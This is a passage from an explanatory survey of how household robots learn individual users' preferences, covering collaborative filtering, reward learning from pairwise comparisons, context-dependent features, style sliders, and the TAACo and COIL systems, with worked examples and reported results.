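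Data about which pairs of items belong together also doesn't include which shelf they belong on. In an empty cupboard, the robot can work out that the tins belong together, but not that Ines wants them at the bottom because they are heavy.

### A retest on people's own arrangements

Ramachandruni and Chernova tested collaborative filtering on PARSEC, their benchmark of people's own household arrangements, which covers 93 kinds of objects in 15 settings. For new users, collaborative filtering put 28% of the objects where the person had put them. The best method, which uses a language model to summarise the person's earlier arrangements, placed 59% correctly.

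Ramachandruni and Chernova think collaborative filtering does badly because similarities between pairs miss the broader cues in a scene. The results fit this explanation. Collaborative filtering scored 33% on grids of identical shelves, where people mainly care about which things go together, and 23% in settings with several types of surface, where people assign things to particular places.

The retest was also harder than the original experiments. PARSEC has 72 people instead of 1,284, and its 93 kinds of objects make 4,278 possible pairs instead of 179, so far more of the table is empty. The benchmark's version learns from a person's earlier arrangements but ignores what is on the shelves now, which the PR2 mainly relied on. The fall from 82% to 28% therefore can't be put down to the choice of people or rooms alone.

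The method's accuracy stayed at 28% on a category of setting absent from training, while the accuracy of ConSOR, which relies on the objects already in place, fell. People's preferences about pairs of objects may carry over from one kind of furniture to another. Alternatively, the method may have learned mostly what everyone does, which would carry over just as well.

Matching a person's exact placement is a strict standard. Ramachandruni and Chernova also asked 108 people to study someone's past arrangements and rank the predictions of four other methods. The rankings showed few significant differences between the methods, which suggests that people accept a range of reasonable placements.

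Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, train a small preference model for each person and room, using only that person's earlier arrangements. The model learns a list of numbers for every object and surface. When two surfaces score almost equally, the system passes the decision to a language model. The combination did better on PARSEC than earlier methods based on language models. By itself, the small model has no data on an object Ines has never put away. The language model can help with such objects, but in a sense this reintroduces other people's habits, since its training text describes the habits of many people.

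Collin and Ayub also test whether a robot can tell that an object doesn't belong on any of the available surfaces. Their benchmark for this, APOR, uses arrangements that a language model generated for 30 invented users, and they warn that these aren't validated data about human preferences.

### Reasons in place of hidden factors

If Ines asks why the robot put the honey with the coffee, the answer is that three unnamed numbers multiplied to a high value. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) object that collaborative filtering captures regularities but not the reasons behind them. They propose four understandable reasons: an object fits the space, it is easy to reach, it belongs with things used for the same task, or it is where most people would look for it.

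In an online study, 63 people arranged objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rated statements about their arrangements, such as that they had put the things they use most within easy reach. The answers supported treating the four reasons as distinct. Fashae and colleagues then gave a planning program a score for each reason and weighted each score by how much the person cared about that reason. They report that the resulting arrangements were close to the participants' own.

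With named weights, Ines could tell the robot to give more weight to reach and less to what other people expect. But the designers have to choose the reasons in advance, and their list doesn't include arranging a display shelf by colour. Latent factors could capture that habit if enough people in the crowd shared it.

### Lasting tastes and passing ones

Online shops and streaming services have developed many other methods for predicting what users want. Huang, Doğan and Gunes (2026), in *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems*, propose building these methods into social robots as interchangeable modules. They separate *long-term preferences*, which stay stable, from *short-term preferences*, which change quickly with recent events. Matrix factorisation over a user's whole history suits long-term preferences. For short-term preferences, they suggest a model that processes a user's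 interactions in order and updates her factors after each one, starting from her long-term factors if the robot has them.

In December, such a robot could detect that Ines has reached for flour and sugar together three times in a week and keep them together for now, without changing what it has learned about her habits during the rest of the year. Huang and colleagues also describe *fine-grained preferences*, which concern particular attributes of an action, such as its purpose or the kind of place where it happens. These could help with differences between rooms, which recent history alone doesn't explain.

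The proposal contains formulas and examples but no experiment. Ozbey and colleagues, from the same Cambridge group, ran a first computational test on the judgements of robot behaviour in living-room scenes. Their model, StARS, assigns factors to people, scenes and robot actions, and adds measured features of each scene to that scene's factors. One person's score for vacuuming can therefore differ between a quiet room and a crowded one.

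Their best model without any information about the person had a typical error of 1.26 points, and its predictions correlated at 0.31 with people's scores. Adding the personal factors reduced the error to 1.09 and raised the correlation to 0.57. Some of this gain may come from learning that certain people give higher scores for everything. Ozbey and colleagues found smaller but consistent gains on a second dataset, in which 12 people judged how a robot moved around a room.

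They held back a random fifth of the ratings, so nearly every person in the test, and most of the scenes, also appeared in training. The test shows that a model can fill gaps in a table of ratings when people's judgements vary with the scene, but it doesn't cover new users or unfamiliar scenes, and no physical robot acted on the predictions. Huang and colleagues list carrying preferences between areas of life, such as from entertainment to education, as an open problem.

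## Scoring robot motions from a person's comparisons

A robot arm can carry a mug across the kitchen along countless slightly different paths, and it will probably never repeat one exactly. Ines can't rank them all, and the robot couldn't judge a new path from a ranking of the few she has seen. It can instead describe each path by a few features, such as its speed and its distance from people, and learn how much she cares about each feature. It can then score any path, including new ones.

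### Teaching Baxter to handle a knife

Researchers at Cornell University's Personal Robotics Lab did this with Baxter, a two-armed robot, in a grocery checkout scenario. The video in Tech Briefs' *Robot Learns Context-Driven User Preferences & How to Safely Handle a Knife* starts with an untrained Baxter frightening a man by passing a knife very close to him.

The user corrects the robot, Baxter, in three rounds. In the first, he moves Baxter's arm by hand so that the knife stays farther from people. The robot updates its model, ranks possible motions and displays its top three in a simulator. In the second round, the user moves the third motion above the other two. In the third, he improves the motion again by rotating the knife. Baxter then handles the knife safely near people.

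Each correction only has to improve on the robot's last proposal, so the user never has to demonstrate a perfect motion. The Cornell researchers say that the mathematical limit on the robot's errors shrinks at the same rate as with an expert teacher. They also report that Baxter then kept the knife pointed away from people and delicate objects in new places. It could do this because the corrections changed how much distance and direction count in its model, instead of storing a path that would only work in one place. The video gives no measurements, so we can't tell how often three rounds would be enough.

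The knife is also an awkward example of a preference, because keeping a blade a safe distance from a customer is a requirement and only the room beyond that is a matter of taste. Setting a minimum distance separately would avoid the trade-offs that Narcomey and colleagues object to.

### One score for every motion

Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, use the most common kind of reward function for motions, a weighted sum of features:

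$$R(\xi) = \omega_1\phi_1(\xi) + \omega_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + \omega_d\phi_d(\xi)$$

Here *ξ* is a motion, each *φ* is one of its *d* features, and each *ω* is the weight the person gives to that feature. This is the same arithmetic as the drinks scores for Ines's morning, except that the robot now has to find the weights.

It can find them by showing her two motions and asking which she prefers. The *Bradley–Terry model* links her answer to the scores:

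$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

This is the Plackett–Luce model for two items, where each item's weight is *e* raised to the power of its score. Her choice depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, she picks each motion half the time, and the larger the difference, the more reliably she picks the higher-scoring one.

Suppose the robot carries a mug past Ines's mother. Motion A has a clearance of 3 and a speed of 1. Motion B is closer and faster, with a clearance of 1 and a speed of 2. The robot assigns equal probability to two hypotheses. Under the first, Ines cares only about clearance, so the weights on clearance and speed are 1 and 0. Under the second, she cares only about speed, so the weights are 0 and 1.

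Under the clearance hypothesis, A scores 3 and B scores 1. The difference is +2, and she would choose A with probability 0.88. Under the speed hypothesis, A scores 1 and B scores 2. The difference is −1, and the probability is 0.27. Ines chooses A. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability it gave to her answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

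$$P(\text{clearance} \mid A) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.27} \approx 0.77$$

One answer has raised the probability of the clearance hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.77. If she chose A again in a second comparison with the same differences, it would rise to 0.91. If she chose B instead, it would fall to 0.35, because someone who cares only about clearance would be quite unlikely to choose B. The robot can therefore recover from a careless answer, though it may need several more comparisons.

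The answer also changes the scores of motions the person wasn't asked about. Motion C is very wide and slow, with a clearance of 4 and a speed of 0.5. Motion D is close and fast, with a clearance of 0.5 and a speed of 3. The table gives each motion's expected score, which is the average of its scores under the two hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.

| Motion | Clearance | Speed | Expected score before | Expected score after |
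|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.53 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.23 |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.18 |
| D | 0.5 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.08 |

Ines has never seen C or D, but the gap between their scores has grown from 0.5 to 2.1 points, and D has dropped below B. The scores changed because her answer was evidence about the weights, and every motion's score depends on the same weights.

A real robot considers far more than two hypotheses, usually by keeping a probability distribution over all possible weights, which it represents with a bell curve or a large sample. It can also ask for a ranking of three or four motions and update the weights with the full Plackett–Luce model.

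### Choosing an informative question

Some pairs of motions are much more useful to ask about than others. The usual measure of a pair's usefulness is *information gain*, which is also used to choose the questions in a decision tree. Here it is the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. It equals the robot's current uncertainty about Ines's answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain on average if the robot had her exact weights. So the best question is one that Ines finds easy to answer but whose answer the robot can't predict.

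Before her first answer, the robot could have chosen among these questions:

| Question | Chance of the first motion if she cares about clearance | If she cares about speed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C or D? | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.71 bits |
| A or B? | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.30 bits |
| A or C? | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.09 bits |

C and D differ so much that her answer would make it almost certain which one she prefers. A and C are both wide and slow, so even someone with clear tastes would often choose inconsistently between them.

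Choosing questions this way means the robot keeps showing Ines mediocre motions, even though its estimate of her preferences improves with each answer. She could reasonably conclude that it isn't learning anything. Dennler and colleagues explain the problem geometrically. Her answer is hardest to predict when the current estimate scores the motions equally, and the search favours sets of motions that are also far apart in feature space. As the estimate gets closer to her true weights, motions chosen this way lie at right angles to those weights, so their scores are close to zero.

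### Questions that also improve

An alternative is to search for good motions directly. CMA-ES (*Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy*) draws a few motions at random from a bell-shaped distribution over feature space, and the person ranks them. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the motions she liked and stretches it in directions that seem promising. The motions improve from round to round, but they are often so similar that she can hardly tell them apart, which makes her rankings less reliable.

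Dennler, Shi and colleagues combine the two ideas in CMA-ES-IG, where IG stands for information gain. The robot draws many motions from the same kind of cloud and sorts them into groups, one for each motion it will show. It picks the centre of each group, so the choices are spread across the promising region. After each ranking, the program moves the cloud and updates its estimate of the weights with Bayes' rule.

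Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) first reported the method in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*. They simulated 100 users, who each answered 30 questions by ranking four motions in each. They measured *alignment*, how closely the direction of the estimated weights matches that of the true weights, and *quality*, the average true score of the motions in the questions. Both range from −1 to 1, and the table shows their averages over all the questions.

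| Number of features | Measure | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Alignment | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 8 | Quality | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 16 | Alignment | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 16 | Quality | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 32 | Alignment | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 32 | Quality | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The zeros mean that, with information gain alone, the motions shown were no better than average throughout, which confirms the geometric argument. CMA-ES-IG also learned the weights more accurately when there were many features. In the 2025 tests with 32 features, it chose a question in about 5 milliseconds, while information gain took more than 6 seconds.

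Information gain was more accurate than CMA-ES-IG when there were few features. In the 2025 tests with four features, its alignment was 0.93, against 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG. The gap was smaller in three of four simulated robot tasks that also used four features. In the fourth, choosing a robot's voice, alignment was 0.85 for information gain and 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG. The 2025 paper concludes that CMA-ES-IG was never worse by more than 0.03, but its own averages for the voice task differ by 0.05.

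Both papers report the same experiment with real people. Fourteen participants, aged 19 to 32, taught a JACO robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon. They also taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to express happiness, sadness and anger with gestures. They ranked three motions at a time and used a different method for each object and each emotion, without knowing the methods' names.

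| | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to use (0–8) | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Robot adapted to me (0–8) | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Overall ranking (0 worst, 2 best) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

People ranked CMA-ES-IG significantly above both alternatives and thought the robot adapted more with it. They found CMA-ES-IG significantly easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain. These results are impressions, because nobody can observe a participant's true weights. The arm's motions had four features and Blossom's had six, and with so few features, information gain learned the weights slightly better in simulation. So people may have preferred a method that learned slightly less about them. That could still be the better choice for a household robot, since someone who thinks the robot isn't learning will probably stop answering its questions.

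### When the robot lacks the right feature

All these methods assume that the features cover what the person cares about. Suppose Ines hates it when the arm carries a full mug over her laptop, but the robot measures only speed and clearance from people. If two paths have the same speed and clearance but only one crosses the laptop, they get equal scores whatever the weights are. The model then gives each path a 50% chance of being preferred, even if Ines rejects the same one every time.

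The problem gets worse if the missing feature is correlated with one the robot does measure. If the paths that avoid the laptop tend to be slower, the robot will infer that Ines prefers slow motions, and it will move slowly even in rooms where there is no laptop.

A designer can add features by hand, but only the ones she thinks of. An *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each motion into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the motion from them, can find features automatically. These numbers describe the motion well but may not capture what matters to people. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) gives the example of gestures for fear and excitement, which mean very different things even though their joint positions are very similar. A robot can also ask people to label which motions are similar, but the work is tedious and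 doesn't directly benefit them.

The CLEA method uses data that people produce anyway while they customise a robot. Twenty-five participants designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find objects in a room. They chose videos, sounds and head movements to show, for instance, that the robot was searching or had found the object. The search page displayed up to 100 options at a time, and participants could try any of them on the robot. They tried an average of about 73 options each and spent roughly 9 seconds on each option, compared with about 27 seconds per answer when they answered the robot's questions instead.

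CLEA assumes that the options a person tried have something in common that the ignored ones lack. The training program picks two options from one group, say two barking sounds that Ines tried, and one from the other, a chime she skipped. It then adjusts the features to reduce this loss:

$$L = \max\big(d(\text{bark}_1, \text{bark}_2) - d(\text{bark}_1, \text{chime}) + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

Here *d* is the squared distance between two options in feature space, and *α* is a margin. If *d* is 1.0 between the two barks and 1.5 between a bark and the chime, and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.5. The loss reaches zero once the second value exceeds the first by at least 1. Minimizing the loss over many people's choices puts options that people treat alike close together, whatever their physical form.

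The researchers tested the features on 42 new users, who ranked sets of five behaviours. They trained a scoring model on 70% of each person's data and tested it on the rest. For videos and sounds, features trained with both CLEA and an autoencoder gave the most accurate predictions. For head movements, features from an untrained network with random weights did equally well, so there was no sign on this measure that learning the features had helped.

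In a second test, the score had to be a weighted sum of features. Dennler and colleagues tried five sizes of feature set for each type of behaviour, and features that used CLEA gave the best alignment in 13 of the 15 combinations. CLEA alone was best in one of these, and CLEA combined with an autoencoder was best in the other 12, but no single version was best in every combination. The best alignments, averaged over 100 comparisons, were between 0.18 and 0.44, which leaves much of each person's preferences unexplained.

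The results suggest that other people's curiosity can help a robot find features for a new user, but the study didn't test this for arm movements. The method also depends on people being curious. Dennler and colleagues point out that somebody who already knows a robot well may no longer explore, and the robot then has no new clicks to learn from.

### When a feature matters only sometimes

Even with the right features, fixed weights can lead the robot to choose the wrong motion. Suppose the robot's shortest route to the counter passes over the stove. Ines wants it to go around when the stove is hot and take the short route when the stove is cold. Each route's length and distance from the stove are the same whether the stove is hot or cold, so a robot with fixed weights will make the same choice in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

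*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) argues that Ines's underlying preference hasn't changed. She values safety over speed on both occasions, and the heat only determines whether distance from the stove matters for safety. The method therefore passes the measured distance and the state of the scene to a *calibrated feature*, which returns an adjusted value to use in the score. When the stove is cold, every distance should give the same value.

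In this invented example, the calibrated distance has a weight of 2, and going around costs half a point for the extra time:

| Route | Measured distance | Calibrated, hot | Calibrated, cold | Score, hot | Score, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the stove | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Around it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The robot goes around the hot stove and over the cold one, although the weights are the same in both columns.

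To learn the adjustment, the robot shows the user two scenes and asks in which one it does better on a single feature, such as keeping its distance from the stove. The user can also answer that they are equal, and should do so when the stove is cold in both. From those answers, the robot learns when the feature doesn't matter. It then learns the weights from ordinary comparisons and can reuse the calibrated features for other tasks.

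Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Each scene was described by 23 numbers, and the program had to learn which ones affected which feature. The baseline methods learned a shared representation from general preferences over many tasks. After the initial training, calibrated features ordered pairs of scenes up to 15% more accurately than the baselines when there were only 5 to 10 comparisons to learn a new user's weights. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context. The simulated users also followed the structure that the method assumes, which probably improved its results.

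The simulated version did not learn that distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off, or that distance from the laptop is irrelevant when the cup is empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of training scenes, which can leave important situations uncovered. Better-chosen questions might fix this, but the researchers have not yet tested that.

The problem did not appear in a study with 12 people, where each context had only a few levels instead of a continuous range. Each participant answered 100 questions about a utensil's distance from people and another 100 about its distance from the stove. They then rated models trained on the first 25, the first 50 or all 100 answers. All three matched their preferences significantly better than the plain feature. Ratings rose between 25 and 50 answers and then levelled off. Fifty questions about a single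 feature is still a lot to ask of a new resident. Participants also judged only pictures of what the models had learned and did not see a robot use the models.

The answers also varied more than the stove example suggests. For distance from people, six participants shared one general pattern and the other six described five variations of it. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each had their own version. A robot could start with the common pattern and ask Ines fewer questions, but about half the users would need to correct that pattern.

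### Changing the weights with the scene

A robot can also keep the same features and change their weights whenever the scene changes. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) does this for a mobile robot. A user might tell the robot in ordinary language to keep away from people in the kitchen, and a language model stores this as a rule together with its context. A second model describes what the robot's camera sees, including the type of room, the objects, the lighting and whether anyone is there.

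A final language model combines that description with the stored rules and sets a weight between 0 and 1 for each of four preferences: a short route, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed. The program that steers the robot has already learned to drive under many combinations of these weights, so it doesn't need retraining when they change. Reaching the goal and avoiding collisions are fixed objectives, and the system is designed to reject rules that conflict with them. This separates requirements from preferences more clearly than a single learned score does.

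On 27 test scenes, the best language model's weights differed by about 0.1 on average from the values the researchers set by hand. The model they chose for the visual part was less reliable. It identified the room correctly in 98.6% of 70 pictures but found only 53.6% of the objects. If Ines wants the robot to stay away from glass bottles, her rule has no effect for any bottle the model misses.

In trials on a Toyota service robot, the researchers asked it to keep as far from people as possible. Over five runs in each place, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office, from 1.42 to 2.01 in a home and from 0.94 to 1.23 in a supermarket. The weights did not act independently. When the researchers asked for the shortest route in the home, the path shrank from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but the average speed also fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, so this setting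 would not suit someone who wants a short route to save time.

The system also reacts slowly, taking about 10 seconds to interpret the scene and another 3 to set the weights. Sethuraman and colleagues note that this delay doesn't interrupt the steering, which runs separately. But at its normal speed, the robot covered its office route in about 12 seconds. If Ines's mother walked in halfway, the robot could pass her before its weights changed. It would still try to avoid a collision, but it might not give her the extra room Ines asked for.

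In a separate study, 24 people expressed preferences for pictures of indoor scenes and rated the rules that the language models wrote. The ratings were high, and the better model's rules averaged 6.35 out of 7 for interpretability. Participants never saw the robot act on their own preferences, so the study doesn't show whether they would have liked how it drove.

### Choosing a style instead of answering questions

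If Ines already knows how she wants the robot to move, a series of comparisons may be a slow way to tell it. *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) lets people choose a style directly by moving a slider or clicking a point in a square. Each position or point is meant to produce the same style in every task.

The program learns this square from demonstrations. It compresses each demonstration into a task code and a style code, and learns to reconstruct the motion from both. People label the most extreme motions that share a style, such as fast, close driving on a highway and at an intersection. The program learns to give these motions the same style code and pushes different extremes towards different corners. Intermediate styles fall in between, so a user can move gradually from one extreme to another.

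Nemlekar and colleagues compared PECAN with APReL in a driving simulator. With APReL, a person sees two motions at a time and picks the better one, and the system infers the preferred style from these choices. It selects the pairs expected to give the most information. Each participant had to match an assigned speed to within 15 km/h and an assigned following distance to within 5 feet. Ten people took part in the first study without any practice, and ten others practised with each method for 10 minutes before the second.

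| | Attempts with PECAN | Attempts with APReL | People who preferred PECAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without practice | 6.1 | 7.2 | 7 of 10 |
| After practice | 2.1 | 3.9 | 9 of 10 |

An attempt is one click in PECAN or one answered question in APReL. The difference was significant only after practice. That is a good result for PECAN, because APReL was built to define style as speed and distance, while PECAN had to learn this from 24 demonstrations. Some people in the second study complained that APReL offered them a choice between a faster car that kept more distance and a slower one that kept less, when they wanted to increase one and decrease the other.

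But the assigned targets favoured direct choice, because participants knew what they were looking for. Ines may not know how wide a path she likes until she has seen a few. A few people in the first study preferred APReL because they could just watch and decide. Nemlekar and colleagues suggest PECAN for people who often change the robot's style, and answering questions for those who want to set it once.

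In Andriella and colleagues' terms, PECAN is closer to customisation than to personalisation, because the user makes the choice instead of the robot inferring it. It also doesn't respond to context, so Ines would have to move the slider herself whenever her mother visits. The number of labels it needs is another limit, since two aspects of style need examples of four extremes and three need eight, unless people label each aspect separately.

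PECAN's advantage is that one choice applies to several tasks. In another study, 14 people used a slider to set how far a robot arm stayed from them while it handed over a plate, placed a cup and poured coffee. They could preview the first two motions in a simulator, but not the pouring. They needed significantly fewer attempts to get the robot to pour in a given style with PECAN than with an earlier method whose slider behaved differently from task to task. However, all three tasks were in the training data and each participant had demonstrated both extremes of pouring, so the slider carried a style over to a task that the robot already knew how to do in that style.

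## Carrying preferences from one household chore to another

Speed and clearance describe any path a robot arm can take, but no similar pair of measurements describes both making a smoothie and watering the plants. Suppose Ines has told her robot to leave smoothies to her, because she enjoys making them, and to put off noisy jobs while she is asleep. The robot finds the ingredients for a cake on the counter. She has never mentioned cakes, so it has to work out which of her earlier instructions applies.

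TAACo (Task Adaptation using Abstract Concepts), which Patel and Chernova introduced in 2024, makes this kind of prediction. For each chore, it chooses among four responses: do it now, do it later, remind the person, or leave it alone. A separate program has to carry out the chore.

### Describing a chore by concepts

TAACo starts from a short written description of the action, the wider activity, the objects and the location. It adds eight yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as whether the user is asleep, is in a rush or has guests. For example, one chore in Patel and Chernova's data is putting fruit in a blender to make a smoothie on a weekend when the user is in a rush.

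GPT-4, a language model, then judges how well each part of the chore matches each of a list of *abstract concepts*. These are general descriptions that can apply to many chores, such as "fragile" or "noisy". The list starts with a basic set and grows when a person gives a reason that it doesn't cover. The people in the study ended up with 23 to 27 concepts each. For the smoothie, some of the matches might look like this (the scores are invented):

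| Part of the chore | Concept | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Action: putting fruit in the blender | Enjoyable to do oneself, for someone who likes making food | 0.9 |
| Object: blender | Noisy | 0.8 |
| Activity: making a smoothie | Mundane chore | 0.3 |
| Object: strawberries | Fragile | 0.2 |

A small neural network, trained on one person's answers, turns these matches into a response. It gives each match an *attention weight*, which controls how much that match contributes. If the person has kept other cooking jobs for herself because she enjoys them, the first row should get most of the weight.

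For the real smoothie, TAACo predicted that the robot should leave it alone because the user might enjoy making it. The person had given the same answer and the same reason. When GPT-4 had to predict the response directly, it chose to make the smoothie at once and gave food preparation as the reason.

The reasons people give are also training data. From the answer alone, a robot can't tell whether Ines kept the smoothie for herself because she enjoys making it or because she doesn't trust a robot with a blender. TAACo's training therefore reduces two errors together:

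$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + 20\,L_{\text{reason}}$$

The first term penalises a wrong response. The second penalises attention on anything other than the reason the person gave.

### Five people with different answers

Patel and Chernova collected preferences from five people aged between 65 and 85. Each person gave answers for 74 to 85 chores, and the data cover 173 distinct chores. To find out how similar people's answers were, they used *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement between two people beyond what chance would produce:

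$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of chores on which the two people agree, and *p_e* is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. Suppose Ines and her housemate both say "do it now" for 50% of chores, "do it later" for 20%, "leave it" for 20% and "remind me" for 10%. They would agree on 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 34% of chores by chance. If they actually agree on 49%, kappa is 0.15/0.66, or about 0.23.

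The real average over all pairs of people was also 0.23, so one person's answers predict another's poorly. TAACo trains a separate network for each person, and a new user has to supply her own answers from the start.

The researchers trained each network on 10 to 40 of a person's answers and tested it on the same person's preferences for other chores. They compared it with GPT-4, which received the same answers and reasons in its prompt, and with a system that turned each reason into a fixed rule, such as leaving any job that involves an electric drill. With 10 answers, TAACo did about as well as GPT-4. With more answers, it did better than GPT-4, while the rule system barely improved. The table shows the results with 40 answers.

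| Method | Right response | Right reason |
|---|---|---|
| TAACo | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | about 61% | 53% |
| Fixed rules | 46% | 41% |
| TAACo without concepts | 58.5% | – |
| TAACo without training on reasons | 64.4% | 26.4% |

Patel and Chernova report that TAACo beat GPT-4 by 16% and the rules by 54%. These are relative improvements, and the table's figure for GPT-4 follows from the 16%. For a person with 80 chores, the gap between TAACo and GPT-4 is about eight chores. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might do better from the same 40 examples. *PARAssist*, a more recent system for predicting which jobs a person wants help with, uses GPT-5.4.

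The fixed rules failed because they seldom applied to a new chore. They produced the right response for only 17% of chores. The system got another 29% right only because it did a chore immediately when it had no rule for it.

The version without concepts instead received a general numerical encoding of the words in the description. It was more than 12 percentage points less accurate and probably did slightly worse than GPT-4, so the concepts account for much of TAACo's advantage. Training on reasons added 6.5 percentage points to the accuracy of the responses and nearly tripled the accuracy of the explanations. The improvement in explanations is less surprising, since the network had learned to reproduce people's reasons.

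The scores for reasons cover only chores where the method chose the right response and the person had given a reason. The comparison between methods is rough because GPT-4 graded its own explanations and the rule system got credit just for naming the right part of the chore.

### The mistakes that remain

For 9% of chores, TAACo would have acted when the person wanted it to do nothing or only give a reminder. In more than half of its errors, it did nothing when the person wanted the chore done or wanted a reminder. In most errors with GPT-4 and the fixed rules, the robot would have done a forbidden chore. TAACo's caution suits a robot that might drill into a wall, but not one that should remind someone to take her medicine.

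Many errors came from the concept scores. In one case, the person wanted the robot to put away pots and pans later because the job is noisy and she was asleep. GPT-4 judged that a pot involves an open flame, and TAACo left the job undone. People also disagree about what a concept covers. For example, they may disagree about whether someone who is particular about her food would mind a robot mixing cake batter. TAACo uses the same scores for everyone, so it can't learn what a concept means to a particular person.

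When the researchers corrected the scores using people's own reasons, accuracy rose to 89%. That figure is optimistic because the corrections used people's reasons for the test chores, which a robot at home would not have.

Even a model with better scores can't learn a preference that is missing from its training examples. One person did not want the robot to touch their pet, but the data contained only two pet-grooming chores, and neither was in the training set. TAACo also had trouble with rare combinations, such as a chore that involves moving around in a tight space while the user is there. Such gaps would probably be more common for someone outside the study, because the researchers chose the eight facts used to describe a situation based on what the five participants cared about.

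### Asking only when the answer is worth it

TAACo learns from whatever answers it has, but it doesn't choose which chores to ask about. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that does, called COIL (Cost-Optimal Interactive Learning). COIL is for a robot that faces a known sequence of jobs, such as sorting objects from a conveyor belt into boxes. For each object, the robot can use a skill it already has, ask the person to teach it a new one, ask the person to do the job, or ask how she wants it done.

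Each option carries a penalty in points. In one simulated setting, the penalty for the person's effort is 80 if she does a job herself, 100 if she teaches a skill and 20 if she answers a question about her preferences. The penalty is 10 for the robot's own work and 100 for putting an object in the wrong place.

COIL treats the choice as a *facility location problem*, the kind a company solves when it decides where to build warehouses. Each warehouse costs money to open, but it can then serve many customers cheaply:

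$$\min_{F'} \; \sum_{i \in F'} f_i + \sum_{j} \min_{i \in F'} c_{ij}$$

Here *F′* is the set of warehouses the company opens, *f_i* is the cost of opening warehouse *i*, and *c_ij* is the cost of serving customer *j* from it. For the robot, learning a skill is like opening a warehouse, and each job is like a customer. If five mugs are coming, teaching the robot costs 100 + 5 × 10 = 150 points, compared with 400 if the person handles them all. For a single banana, teaching would cost 110 points and doing the job herself would cost 80, so the person should put it away herself.

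COIL applies the same test to questions about preferences. For each possible answer, it calculates the cost of the best plan that would follow, then averages these costs, weighted by how likely each answer is. It asks only if that average plus the cost of the question is no higher than the cost of the current plan.

Suppose the robot can already handle mugs, and its best guess about the right box has probability *p* of being correct. With *n* mugs to come, relying on the guess has an expected penalty of 100(1 − *p*)*n*. Asking has a penalty of 20, so it is better to ask if *p* is below 80% for one mug, or below 96% for five. The robot never asks where the banana goes, because it won't be putting the banana away.

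These sums assume that one answer covers all the mugs. After the person gives an answer *x_i* about job *i*, COIL updates its beliefs about that job and every later job *j* that counts as similar:

$$b'_j(\theta) \propto b_j(\theta)\,P(x_i \mid \theta)$$

Here *θ* is a possible preference, such as "blue box", and *b_j(θ)* is the probability that it is right for job *j*. This is Bayes' rule again, but it now also changes beliefs about jobs the person was never asked about. On the conveyor, objects count as similar if they belong to the same category (office, kitchen or toys). If Ines says that a mug goes in the blue box, the robot will predict the same for all other kitchen objects.

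In a simple simulated grid, the update assigns a likelihood of 1 to the place the person names and 0 to all the others. A single answer then determines the place for all similar objects. If the objects were not actually alike, this rule can't correct the error later, because a probability of zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

### How much the planning saved

Vats and colleagues compared COIL with several other methods. C-ADL was usually the strongest of these. Like COIL, it plans what to learn, but it asks about a preference whenever it is less than 80% confident. The table shows average total costs and numbers of preference questions.

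| Test | Cost, COIL | Cost, C-ADL | Questions, COIL | Questions, C-ADL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, cheap teaching | 631 | 631 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Grid, medium teaching | 840 | 893 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Grid, expensive teaching | 1,158 | 1,200 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| Simulated arm, medium teaching | 1,722 | 1,990 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Real conveyor | 870 | 1,075 | 1.5 | 14 |

On the grid, the difference between the two was significant only with medium teaching costs. The simulated arm had to deal with mugs too wide for its gripper. COIL lowered its estimate of the chance that teaching would work and left those mugs to the person, which accounts for part of its advantage with the arm.

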